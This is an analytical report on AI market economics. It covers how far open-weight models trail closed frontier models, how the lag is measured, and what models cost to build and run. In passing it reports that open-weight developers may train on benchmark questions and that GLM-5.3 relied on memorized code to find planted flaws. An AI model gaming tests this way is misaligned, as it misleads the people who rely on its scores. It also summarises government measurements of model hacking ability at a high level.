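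An open model with 90 percent of a closed model's performance can have much less than 90 percent of its value. If the closed model answers 90 percent of questions correctly, the open one answers about 81 percent correctly and makes nearly twice as many mistakes. The chance of getting ten such questions right in a row is about 35 percent for the closed model and 12 percent for the open one. Frank Nagle told MIT Sloan that most organizations do not need to pay six times as much for the small improvement closed models offer. That may be right for many of them, but a buyer who needs long chains of correct steps may reasonably pay that much.

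This explanation covers only the cases in which the closed model was better, and often it was not. Alibaba's open model Qwen 235B beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on science questions (75 percent against 67) and a coding test (52 against 46), and it cost $0.18 per million tokens against $2.00. GPT-4.1 still received far more use. Across all models, Nagle and Yue estimated that open ones got 63 to 88 percent less usage than closed ones with the same price and scores. These are correlations, and they are weaker in some versions of the analysis, but open models had lower estimated usage in every version.

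Nagle and Yue list several reasons buyers may have paid more. The tests may miss qualities that matter in daily use, such as style, safety or how rarely a model invents facts. Companies adapt their instructions and software to one model, so switching to another takes time. A large supplier can also be held responsible when things go wrong. Other buyers may not have known that a better and cheaper model existed, or may have believed that a Chinese model sends their data to China even when an American company hosts it. Nagle and Yue could not determine which of these reasons mattered most.

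Income that comes from habit and trust will survive the arrival of an equally capable open model, so commoditization would shrink the prize more slowly than premise 2 assumes. But such income also depends less on having the best model in any particular month, so it may be a weaker reason to race than income from a lead in capability.

Nagle and Yue estimate that switching could save the whole market $24.8 billion a year, or about 70 percent of spending. They assume that the rest of the market behaves like OpenRouter, which handles less than 1 percent of it. OpenRouter's customers are probably more willing than most to try new models, which would make the estimate too low. But the saving is real only if the closed models had no hidden advantages, which is in doubt.

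The 80 to 20 split on OpenRouter has not lasted. Tunguz, an investor who follows the platform, reported in 2026 that open-weight models had reached 69.1 percent of tokens in a snapshot of named open and closed models. Some of the 2025 preference for closed models was therefore probably inertia or unfamiliarity. But token shares don't measure spending, and closed models could still earn most of the money if they handle the tasks buyers pay most for.

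### Why followers catch up on some measures and not on others

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, asked whether a follower with a fixed budget can ever catch a leader whose spending on training grows exponentially. They assumed that both benefit from better chips and methods. Effective compute is the amount of computing used in training, adjusted for these improvements. If both start with *C₀* and the improvements multiply effective compute by *a* each year, the follower has *aᵗC₀* after *t* years. The leader also spends more each year, so it has *bᵗC₀*, where *b* is larger than *a*. The ratio of the leader's effective compute to the follower's therefore grows without limit.

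Performance P(C) is some measure that never falls as effective compute C rises. Fogelson and colleagues call the measure "meek" if the difference

P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀)

shrinks to zero over time, and "mighty" if it does not. Any measure with an upper limit is meek, because both developers climb towards the same limit and the leader runs out of room. The gap usually widens at first and closes only later.

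A measure with no upper limit is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log C, given some conditions on how smoothly it grows. The logarithm of effective compute is roughly t log b for the leader and t log a for the follower, so the gap between them keeps widening. Their ratio is fixed, so taking the logarithm again gives a constant gap of log(log b / log a). Any measure that rises faster than log log C leaves the follower permanently behind. Most of the unbounded measures in the paper, including the length of task a model can complete, rise much faster than that with training compute.

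The same progress can look small on one measure and large on another. Suppose a model gets each step of a task right with probability 1 − ε, and a single mistake ruins the task. The longest task it completes half the time has n steps, where (1 − ε)ⁿ = 0.5, so n is about 0.69/ε. Suppose also that the leader and follower both start with a 4 percent error rate per step, and that the leader halves its rate every year and the follower every two years. These speeds are only for illustration.

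| Years | Leader, steps right | Follower, steps right | Gap (percentage points) | Leader, longest task | Follower, longest task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | 96% | 0 | 17 steps | 17 steps |
| 2 | 99% | 98% | 1.0 | 69 steps | 34 steps |
| 4 | 99.75% | 99% | 0.75 | 277 steps | 69 steps |
| 8 | 99.98% | 99.75% | 0.23 | about 4,400 steps | 277 steps |

By the eighth year, the two models perform almost equally well on single steps, but the leader completes tasks sixteen times as long.

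Fogelson and colleagues illustrate the choice with two software engineers. One checks the model's work every few hours and wants each stretch to be correct. Accuracy cannot exceed 100 percent, so she will eventually see no difference between the models. The other wants to hand over the longest task she can at a tolerable risk of failure, so she will keep paying for the leading model. People who use chess engines only to beat human players are already in the first engineer's position. A cheap phone can now beat the world champion, so they gain nothing from a stronger engine, even though engines may keep improving for a very long time.

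A bounded measure does not always protect the follower. If a government gives a contract to whichever model scores highest, the leader wins it even if its lead is only a tenth of a point. Fogelson and colleagues say their framework does not cover such contests. Some gains that matter to governments, such as an advantage over a rival's cyber defences, may also go to whoever is ahead, even by a little.

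The convergence result also concerns the long run, and the paper gives no date for it. In the meantime, a leader can pull away even on bounded measures. Real followers also differ from the one in the model. Their budgets grow, which helps them, but leaders keep some methods secret, which slows followers down. Fogelson and colleagues accept that secrecy would delay convergence on bounded measures but argue that convergence would still happen as long as some progress is shared. They also note that the leader's spending will keep growing exponentially only if its revenue keeps up.

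### Whether capability will mature

The contrast with drugs is strongest while frontier models keep improving, and some people expect that improvement to slow. In *Up the Stack*, Narayanan and Kapur describe AI developers as stuck on an "upgrade treadmill", where they must spend more than their revenue on the next training run because each run still produces a better model. When the treadmill slows, they argue, several companies will be selling nearly the same thing to customers who can easily switch, and the price of running a model will fall towards marginal cost. Economists call the underlying result the Bertrand paradox, in which two sellers of identical goods are enough to eliminate profit because each can take the whole market by slightly undercutting the other.

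If they are right, the comparison with generic drugs is premature, not wrong. Their argument does not require AI to stop improving altogether, and they expect gains to continue from better tools and from more computing when models are used. It requires only that training a new model stops giving its developer something customers will pay extra for. They also think leading models are already largely undifferentiated, which is hard to reconcile with how buyers behaved in 2025.

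A plateau would show up in several kinds of data:

| Measure | While the frontier is moving | At a plateau |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on tests that still have room at the top | Rises with each generation | Stays flat through several generations |
| Gap between the open follower and the best closed model | Narrows, then widens again at the next closed release | Narrows and stays near zero, even on the hardest tasks |
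| Most-used models | Change every few months | Stay the same for years |
| Price of a closed model | Stays at its launch level until a successor replaces it | Falls during the model's life |
| Capability of the models people use | Rises when better models appear | Stops rising even when better models appear |

The condition in the first row matters because scores on a test will level off when models are already close to 100 percent, whether or not their capability has stopped improving. Fogelson and colleagues would expect a flat score on a bounded measure even if the leader were pulling further ahead on an unbounded one.

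The evidence from 2025 and the first half of 2026 fits the middle column much better. None of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had existed in February of that year. Lambert wrote in February 2026 that the gap between open and closed models was holding steady at around six months, because closed developers kept making more valuable tasks possible. He also writes in Interconnects that closed developers earn from the top end of knowledge work while the open-model economy develops more slowly. In July 2026, the strongest closed models still sold at a large premium.

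However, markets for different tasks may mature at different times. Translation already looks like a mature market, and most usage in 2025 went to models well below the frontier. The claim about racing therefore depends partly on whether new tasks for frontier models appear faster than weaker models become good enough for old ones. If they do, a developer can keep earning from its lead even as every task gets cheap.

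Even then, any one model may earn money only briefly. *This is why we can't have nice things*, by the newsletter writer benn, compares a frontier model to a big-budget film, which costs a great deal to make, earns a fortune for about a month and then sells cheaply. A film studio in that position has to keep making expensive films. That comparison fits the frontier tasks better than generic drugs do, and it predicts continued heavy spending on new models, rather than a slowdown, for as long as customers keep paying.

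### Whether the old products stood still

Software and drugs also change, so the contrast between fixed and changing products is not clear-cut. Microsoft kept releasing new versions of Windows, and the programmers who maintain Linux still publish a new version of its core every few months. In Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat's model, the value of both systems keeps rising. Drug companies also sell improved versions of their own pills, such as a tablet that patients take once a day instead of three times.

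In both software and generic drugs, the part that had to be copied stayed the same. New versions of Linux run most old programs, so a customer who moved from Unix could keep using them while both systems improved. Regulators treat a once-a-day version of a drug as a separate product, and the generic of the older tablet remains an exact copy of something that still treats the disease.

Copying a product that kept changing was much harder. Wine is free software that imitates the interface of Windows so that Windows programs can run on Linux. Its programmers started in 1993 and did not release version 1.0 until 2008. Microsoft kept adding to the interface during those years and had not published a full description of it, so changes to Windows were only part of the difficulty. Still, Windows kept its price for much longer than commercial Unix did, as one would expect if a changing product is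 harder to commoditize.

Operating systems also give some support to Narayanan and Kapur's argument. Many people kept Windows XP, which Microsoft released in 2001, for more than a decade because it did what they needed and newer versions weren't enough of an improvement to make them switch. Windows was still changing, but XP had already passed the good-enough threshold for those users.

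## How many months open models trail the frontier

While frontier models keep improving, a closed developer can sell abilities that no open-weight model has yet. The lag roughly measures how long any one model keeps that advantage. Most recent estimates fall between two and ten months, and much of the spread comes from differences in how researchers measure the lag.

### Measuring a lag

Researchers measure the lag by choosing a score on a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models, and counting the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to reach it. *How far behind are open models?* (Ihle et al., 2026) explains this method using OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model trained to work through a problem at length before answering, on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek released R1, which reached several of the same benchmark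 scores, 130 days later, on 20 January 2025, so the lag was about 4.3 months.

The estimated lag depends on what counts as matching a closed model's score. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) also measures from o1-preview's release, but it averages several benchmarks into one score. R1 fell 12 points short of o1-preview on that average, and only an updated R1 closed the gap in May 2025. That makes the lag 8.5 months, about twice as long.

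The 4.3 months can describe either January 2025 or September 2024. In January 2025, the backward-looking lag was 4.3 months, meaning that the best open-weight model equalled the best closed model of 4.3 months earlier. The forward-looking lag is the time until an open-weight model equals the current closed models. In September 2024 it was also 4.3 months, but nobody could know that until R1 came out.

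A company deciding how much to spend on its next model needs to know how long its lead will last, which is the forward-looking lag. Researchers can measure only the backward-looking lag. Averaging the forward-looking lags of recent closed models would give too short an estimate, because it would include only the models that followers had already matched, which are the ones they matched quickly. Ihle and colleagues avoid this bias by recording each lag at the release date of the open-weight model.

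If an open-weight model's lag is measured from the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score, the lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measures this lag for each major open-weight release, using the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts older and newer models on one scale. When the weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November 2026, it was 64 days behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which had about the same score. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, though neither model had changed. The lag on release day is therefore shorter than the average lag over time for buyers of open-weight models.

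### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025 it reported that open-weight models had trailed closed models on this index by an average of about three months since January 2023. The lag varied widely. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model for several weeks in 2024. In May 2026 Epoch AI used a different method for the first five months of the year. For each day, it found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model.

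The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), examined a single model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, on nine benchmarks in five fields. It treated models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model has a capability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ),

where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when capability and difficulty are the same. CAISI then found the values that best fit all the results. DeepSeek V4 Pro came out at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1260, on a scale where every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 therefore had about twelve times the odds. On a task where DeepSeek V4 Pro had an even chance, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time. The closest match to DeepSeek V4 Pro was GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

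Several groups have measured the lag on hacking skills, partly because governments worry about them most. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared models on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and on simulated networks that a model must break into step by step. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, performed like closed models released four months earlier. On the simulated networks, it got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reported on a study by Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, which measured the length of hacking task a model can complete and put open models about 5.7 months behind. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on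 cyber*, from October 2026, placed Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, on a version of Epoch's index limited to hacking.

The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested Kimi K3 together shortly before Moonshot was due to release its weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places the model above GLM-5.2 and well below the frontier, but does not convert the gap into months. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the strongest American models step 28 or 29. K3 failed to take full control of the target program in any of 41 exploit-writing tasks, while the strongest models managed it in about 20. The institutes could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted K3, so this assessment is less certain than their others.

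| Who, and when | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best open-weight and best closed models on one general index, 2023 to 2025 | About 3 months (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3) |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The same index, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| Ihle and colleagues, 2026 | Score thresholds on 17 benchmarks | 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks, 8 to 10 on private ones |
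| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models on nine benchmarks | About 8 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on hacking tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| UK AISI and CAISI, July 2026 | Kimi K3 on a few hacking tests | No figure in months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 on Epoch's hacking index | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Major open-weight releases since 2024 on one general index | Roughly 2 to 6 months at release |

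### Why the estimates differ

The largest disagreement is between public and private tests. According to DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro was about as capable as closed models two months old, not eight. CAISI's results agree with DeepSeek's on some public benchmarks. V4 Pro scored 90 percent on GPQA's science questions, against 91 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. But on PortBench, an unpublished programming test that CAISI wrote, V4 Pro scored 44 percent, against 60 for Opus 4.6 and 78 for GPT-5.5. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw any results, so it did not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly.

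Ihle and colleagues found the same pattern across many models, with a lag almost twice as long on private benchmarks. They suspect that developers of open-weight models leave some test questions in their training data, train specifically for the tests, or both. They speculate that the lag on real work is probably longer still, because large closed developers learn from more paying customers and care less about benchmark scores. That would help explain why so many customers in 2025 paid more for closed models with similar scores.

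Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes tests in which the security firm Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80 percent of the successful attempts that Irregular examined, code memorized in training contributed to the answer, though sometimes it only confirmed what the model had already found. Irregular had seen closed models do the same. The finding is a good reason to distrust tests built on public code, but it does not show that such tests favor open-weight models over closed ones.

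Private tests can exaggerate the lag. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks among the 17, and has access to most of its problems. Testers who want to keep their questions secret also tend to avoid Chinese developers' own services and run the models through other hosts, whose faults can lower the scores. CAISI ran V4 Pro itself and checked that it could reproduce DeepSeek's published GPQA score. It still found a lag of about eight months, so poor hosting is unlikely to explain that estimate, though it may account for some of the eight to ten months that Ihle and colleagues found.

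Some of the difference comes from how each method calculates the lag. Suppose closed models first score 40 percent on a test in January, 50 percent in April and 60 percent in July, and an open-weight model scores 60 percent in October. Raschka's method compares the open-weight model with the first closed model that did as well, which gives a lag of about three months. Ihle and colleagues calculate a separate lag for each threshold, which gives nine, six and three months, or six on average. Their method measures how long each closed advance went unmatched, so it gives longer lags when open-weight models improve in big jumps.

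The estimated lag also depends on how the models' scores are compared. For its May 2026 estimate, Epoch AI counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher than the closed model in at least 5 percent of statistical re-runs of the index. If Epoch had required a higher score outright, the lag would have been six months instead of four. Epoch also found that the average gap in points was similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. That comparison suggests a lag of about eight months from the same scores.

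The lag also depends on the choice of tasks. UK AISI's longer lag on simulated networks is what we would expect if small differences in reliability add up over a long task, as in the previous section's example of models with nearly equal accuracy per step. But UK AISI treats this as weaker evidence than its results on short tasks, because it has few such networks and cannot tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of the plan. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings, also reports a longer lag outside hacking, with open-weight models about seven months behind at reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

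Kimi K3's position relative to the frontier varied widely between tests. It scored higher than Claude Fable 5, released only weeks earlier, on Cloutier and colleagues' programming and office tasks, but it was 95 days behind on Raschka's index and well short of the frontier in the government hacking tests. Cloutier and colleagues still preferred Claude Fable 5 for their own work, partly because Anthropic had built better software around it and partly because they think developers can train for public benchmarks too easily.

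All these lags start on the day a closed model becomes available, which can be long after its developer has it. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it, and Cloutier and colleagues allow for a delay of 114 days before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Published open-weight models can therefore trail the models closed developers have internally by several months more than the usual estimates. The release date matters most to a company that wants to earn money from its lead, since it cannot sell an unreleased model. The date the developer first has the model matters more to a company or government that wants to use it for security or to help build the next one. Open-weight developers also hold models back, so the correction is probably smaller than the full delay.

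### Whether the lag is changing

Epoch's estimates rose from three months to four, but they were made with different methods, and four months is well within the uncertainty of the earlier figure. Ihle and colleagues found that the lag was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. UK AISI, looking only at hacking, found that it shrank from 6–10 months for models released in early and mid 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026. These findings do not strictly contradict one another, since open models can gain ground on one skill and lose it on others, but they make it hard to say that the lag has a single trend.

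Predictions from one index have done badly. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, published in June 2026, AI company founder Dborin (2026) drew a straight line through open models' shrinking lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and found that it would reach zero on 3 December. He did not believe this prediction, and when he repeated the exercise with 18 benchmarks, the average lag was flat at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka found the best open-weight model 93 days behind on a related Artificial Analysis index.

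Cloutier and colleagues argue that the lag moves in cycles. A closed developer finds a new way to improve models, such as training them to reason at length or use a computer, and moves ahead. Others work out what it did and copy it, until the next discovery starts the cycle again. The researchers divide the record into three such periods and find that, in each new period, open-weight models took about half as long as in the previous one to catch up with the first leading closed model. They took 8.5 months in the second period and 4.8 in the third.

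The cycles fit most of the other evidence, including the closed gap in mid-2024 and its return with o1-preview. The halving is less convincing because it rests on three periods, and the authors chose each period's start and benchmarks after the fact. Closed releases also sped up, from a leading model every 120 days on average in the second period to one every 51 days in the third. Open-weight models caught up in fewer days in the third period, but this took nearly three release intervals, up from about two in the second.

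Some observers expect the lag to grow. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware, November 2026) suggested that it could reach nine months for Chinese models, though this is a forecast without new measurements to support it. The US government had tightened its rules on Asian data centres that rent advanced chips to Chinese companies, and Zhipu had reportedly delayed releases as a result. American developers had also strengthened their defences against distillation, and distillation probably accounts for some of the short lags so far. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out the same month with one of the shortest lags in Raschka's data, but Moonshot probably did much of the work on it before the new restrictions took effect.

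The measurements suggest that open models have trailed the frontier by two to ten months since early 2025. It seems sensible to distrust public benchmarks, so the lag for demanding work is more likely to be in the upper half of that range.

### Compared with drugs and operating systems

Copies took years or decades to arrive in the older cases, compared with months in AI. Linux came 22 years after Unix, and a drug's effective exclusivity usually lasts between five and fourteen years. Even five years is ten times as long as a lag of six months.

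A drug company also knows much more than a frontier AI developer about when its lead will end. Before it spends anything on trials, it knows that the law will protect a successful new drug for at least five years, and it can look up when its patents expire. A generic maker might challenge those patents successfully, but that would not shorten the guaranteed years. The company can therefore decide whether the expected sales justify the research and time its next product for the year when copies arrive.

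An AI developer has no guaranteed minimum lead and no fixed date when its lead expires, because the lead ends when someone else finishes training a good enough model and chooses to publish it. On Raschka's index, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind the frontier at release, R1 was 130, Kimi K3 was 95, Amazon's Ergo was 175 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. A company could reasonably expect its next model to stay ahead of open-weight models for about three to six months on such an index. It could not tell investors that the lead will last until a given quarter, or sue to keep a competitor out unless the competitor had broken some other rule.

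A closed rival may also end a developer's lead before any open-weight model does. Between 5 February and 16 April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released five models that scored between 155.3 and 156.6 on Epoch AI's index, a range much smaller than the uncertainty in each score. The best open-weight model that April scored 151.6. If the index is a fair guide, the three closed developers had almost no lead over one another, but all three were months ahead of the best open-weight model. Drug companies also compete with rival brands, but a free copy may not be the first thing to shorten an AI developer's lead.

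### What a short lag does to the incentive to race

A short lag supports the claim that free models slow the race, because developers have little time to earn back the cost of a model. If buyers switch as soon as a free equivalent appears, some models will lose money and investors should be less willing to fund the next one. This is the strongest form of Ball's argument. The history of generic drugs cannot refute it, because the original drug makers had years of protected sales.

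The lag is based on models' scores rather than their sales. In 2025, customers often kept paying for a closed model after a cheaper open one had matched it, so a developer may keep earning from a model for a while after it loses its lead. The drug comparison is weaker here because pharmacists can often substitute a generic for a brand-name drug without asking the doctor, whereas companies need time and work to switch models.

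A short lag also makes it costly to stop releasing better models. Suppose open-weight models always match a closed model after five months and the leading developer releases a better model every two months. The developer will always have a better model to sell than any open one. If it stops releasing for a year, it will keep that advantage for only the first five months. A drug company that stopped its research for a year would keep its exclusivity on the drugs it already sells, and the loss would come years later, when it had fewer new drugs to replace them.

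The release record is consistent with this, since closed developers released new models more often as open-weight models took less time to catch up. But they were also competing hard with one another, and they may have released more often because they had found ways to improve a model without training a new one from scratch. The record does not show how much of the faster pace was a response to open-weight models.

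These two effects need not cancel out. Developers that cannot recover a model's cost within a few months have good reason to leave the frontier, while those that can have good reason not to pause. Weaker drug companies retreated from areas with many generics while the strongest barely cut back, and a short lag might affect AI developers similarly. That could leave fewer companies at the frontier, each moving as fast as before. Whether a company can recover its costs depends on its revenue and spending as well as time.

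For governments, the lag matters mostly as warning time. UK AISI describes it as a window in which defenders with access to the best closed models can fix weaknesses before anyone can download a model with similar hacking skills and no safeguards. In July 2026 it cautioned that its estimate of 4 to 7 months could not predict how soon open-weight models would match the large jump it had seen in April from Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in August. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's own tests, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on Google's Chrome browser engine in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview. That is a forward-looking lag of about four months on one public benchmark, while Barry's broader index puts the same model six to seven months behind. A government that relies on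 a technical lead for its security has at most several months to use it, which is a reason both to spend more on defence and to want the next model sooner.

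## What it costs to build, copy and run a model

The more a model costs, the harder it is for a developer to earn that cost back within a few months. Whether training compute (the computing power used to train the model) dominates the cost, as people often say, depends on what counts as training. The run that produces the published model takes a small part of an AI company's budget. All the computing for research and training together is usually the largest expense, but it came to less than half of spending at two of the three companies below.

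### Where the money goes

Epoch AI broke down the 2025 spending of Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai). The Chinese figures come from the prospectuses both companies published before listing in Hong Kong in January 2026. Anthropic's figures are less reliable because they come from press reports of its own "optimistic" projections in late 2025.

| Millions of US dollars | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Zhipu, January to June 2025 |
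|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |
| Total expenses | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |
| Compute for research and training | 4,100 (42%) | 142 (45%) | 183 (59%) |
| Compute for serving users | 2,700 (28%) | 38 (12%) | 9 (3%) |
| Staff | 2,900 (30%), including other costs | 48 (15%) | 72 (23%) |
| Other | – | 86 (27%) | 48 (15%) |

The third row covers much more than the final training run, which produces the released model. Before that run, researchers test ideas in small experiments, check whether methods still work at larger scale, use other models to write training data, and train some models that the company never releases.

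Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the final run's share. They added up the computing behind the models each company released, allowing a delay of one quarter because a company pays for a model before it comes out. They then converted it into dollars:

cost = operations ÷ (chip's peak speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

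Utilization is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip achieves. Denain and Wu put it at 15 to 35 percent for most training and assumed a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. Under these assumptions, a run of 10²⁵ operations on chips with a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second costs from about $12 million to about $56 million, so any single estimate is rough.

Final training runs made up 9.6 percent of spending on research and training compute at OpenAI in 2024 (about $500 million out of $5 billion), 12.3 percent at Zhipu and 22.6 percent at MiniMax. If these shares also hold for the periods in the table, final runs were about 10 percent of MiniMax's total expenses and 7 percent of Zhipu's. Both companies spent more on staff than on final runs.

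Anthropic published its own figures in October 2026, when it filed to go public. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the company spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of the year, including $2.38 billion to serve paying customers. The outlet estimated that free users accounted for at most $640 million, and that training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude accounted for at least $5.93 billion. Training, research and internal use therefore made up at least 35 percent of operating expenses, which were about $17 billion.

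Anthropic spent more on selling Claude than on running it for paying customers. *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (Hindustan Times) put sales, marketing and partnership costs at $3.2 billion, mostly fees to partners such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which resell Claude through their cloud services.

After the cost of serving customers, Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue, up from 12 cents a year earlier. A free rival would therefore have to push Anthropic's prices down very far before Anthropic lost money on each sale. But lower prices would shrink the margin that pays for research, and Anthropic still made an operating loss of $693 million over the six months.

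### A fixed cost that returns and grows

Like drugs and software, AI models cost a lot to develop and little to copy, so the comparison behind the claim about racing is sound up to this point.

But an AI developer has to pay the fixed cost again for each new model, and that cost keeps growing. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reported that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's spending has roughly tripled each year, and Epoch AI reported that OpenAI had committed to about $50 billion for 2026.

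Much of this growth comes from serving more customers, but spending on training, research and internal use has grown faster. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, Anthropic's estimated spending on these rose about five times, while its cost of serving paying customers rose 2.3 times.

The computing used in final training runs is a poor guide to the trend in development costs. GPT-5's final run used less computing than that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5. But Epoch AI thought GPT-5 had probably cost more to develop overall, because OpenAI's projected spending on research and training compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

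Developers also commit to much of this spending long before they know what they will earn. Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and must make many of the payments whether or not it uses the capacity. By November 2026 its commitments were about $895 billion, of which roughly $70 billion was due within a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said the company could go bankrupt if its revenue grew fivefold in a year when it had planned for tenfold.

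A strong free model can do little to cut a developer's spending in the year it appears. It could still affect the contracts the company signs next, or the price at which investors will buy its shares. It could also leave the company unable to afford a commitment that had looked affordable, which would give it a strong reason to release something better quickly.

So far, revenue has mostly kept pace. Anthropic made its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter of 2026. Its $567 million loss in the third quarter included a $2 billion non-cash charge for a donation-matching programme. In the same quarter, it bought $5 billion of short-term computing at well above its usual rates because customers wanted more than it could supply. That demand is evidence that Anthropic was not losing its customers to free models.

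### Running a model takes expensive machines

Installing Linux on one more server costs almost nothing, because the owner has already paid for the machine and Linux uses little of its capacity. A model needs special hardware, and each additional user takes up more of it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, just loading the model fills the memory of about 20 Nvidia H200 chips, which cost tens of thousands of dollars each. Compression can reduce the memory needed, but K3 will still not fit on an office computer.

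According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and only $0.9 billion a year to operate. Most of the cost of running a model is therefore the cost of the equipment, and the marginal cost depends on whether chips are idle. If they are, one more answer costs little more than the electricity, but when customers want more computing than is available, as in 2026, serving one means turning another away, and the price of renting a chip reflects that.

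Taboga describes the cost of renting chips as the upper limit on what hosts could charge for DeepSeek's R1. A host that has to stay in business also can't charge less than that cost. Releasing a model's weights can remove the developer's mark-up from the price of an answer, but not the chip owner's. Moonshot had trouble meeting demand even for its own model, and paused new subscriptions shortly after announcing K3.

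A large developer can often run a model more cheaply than a user who has downloaded the weights, because the developer buys chips in bulk and keeps them in use. By contrast, a generic maker can usually make a pill about as cheaply as the originator.

### What DeepSeek's low figures leave out

The best-known evidence that catching up is cheap is the $5.576 million that DeepSeek reported for training V3, the base model it published in December 2024. DeepSeek calculated this by multiplying the 2.788 million Nvidia H800 chip-hours used in the final run by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. A later peer-reviewed paper put the cost of the reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1 at $294,000. In this stage, the model practises on problems and an algorithm rewards successful attempts.

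The $294,000 applies only to a developer that already has V3, so the cost of building R1 from nothing has to include both figures, which add up to $5.87 million. As Taboga notes, the V3 figure leaves out DeepSeek's earlier research and its experiments with different designs. If DeepSeek's final runs took the same share of its research and training compute as those of OpenAI, Zhipu and MiniMax, the total would be between $26 million and $61 million. This is only an illustration, since DeepSeek may well have been more frugal than the other three.

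That total still leaves out staff costs, and it is based on a rental price, which applies only if a company can rent about 2,000 chips for two months and then return them. A company that buys its chips has to pay for them up front and keep them in use afterwards. It also has to pay for V3's successor, because a follower that stops after one model soon falls behind.

The reported figure was still very low. Taboga compares it with the Stanford AI Index's estimates of $79 million for GPT-4 and $170 million for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which also cover only the computing for training. DeepSeek reported most of its numbers itself, and later analysts doubted them, but a large saving on the final training run is plausible. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that R1 took about a tenth as many operations to train as OpenAI's o1, although the figure for o1 is a guess.

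### What followers spend

The Chinese prospectuses give a better idea of what it costs to keep up each year. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. The breakdown above gives a similar ratio. If the two Chinese companies had continued at the same rate for the full year, they would together have spent about $620 million, compared with Anthropic's $6.8 billion.

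These companies spend a small fraction of what Anthropic spends and release open-weight models that trail the frontier by months. This is good evidence that free models threaten the prize, because a leader cannot keep followers far behind through its budget alone.

Hundreds of millions of dollars a year is still far more than a generic maker pays for bioequivalence tests and production. MiniMax spent about six dollars for every dollar of revenue, and Zhipu more than eleven. The makers of generic Lipitor did not need outside investors to keep covering losses like these, because they could expect to recover their costs from sales within a few years.

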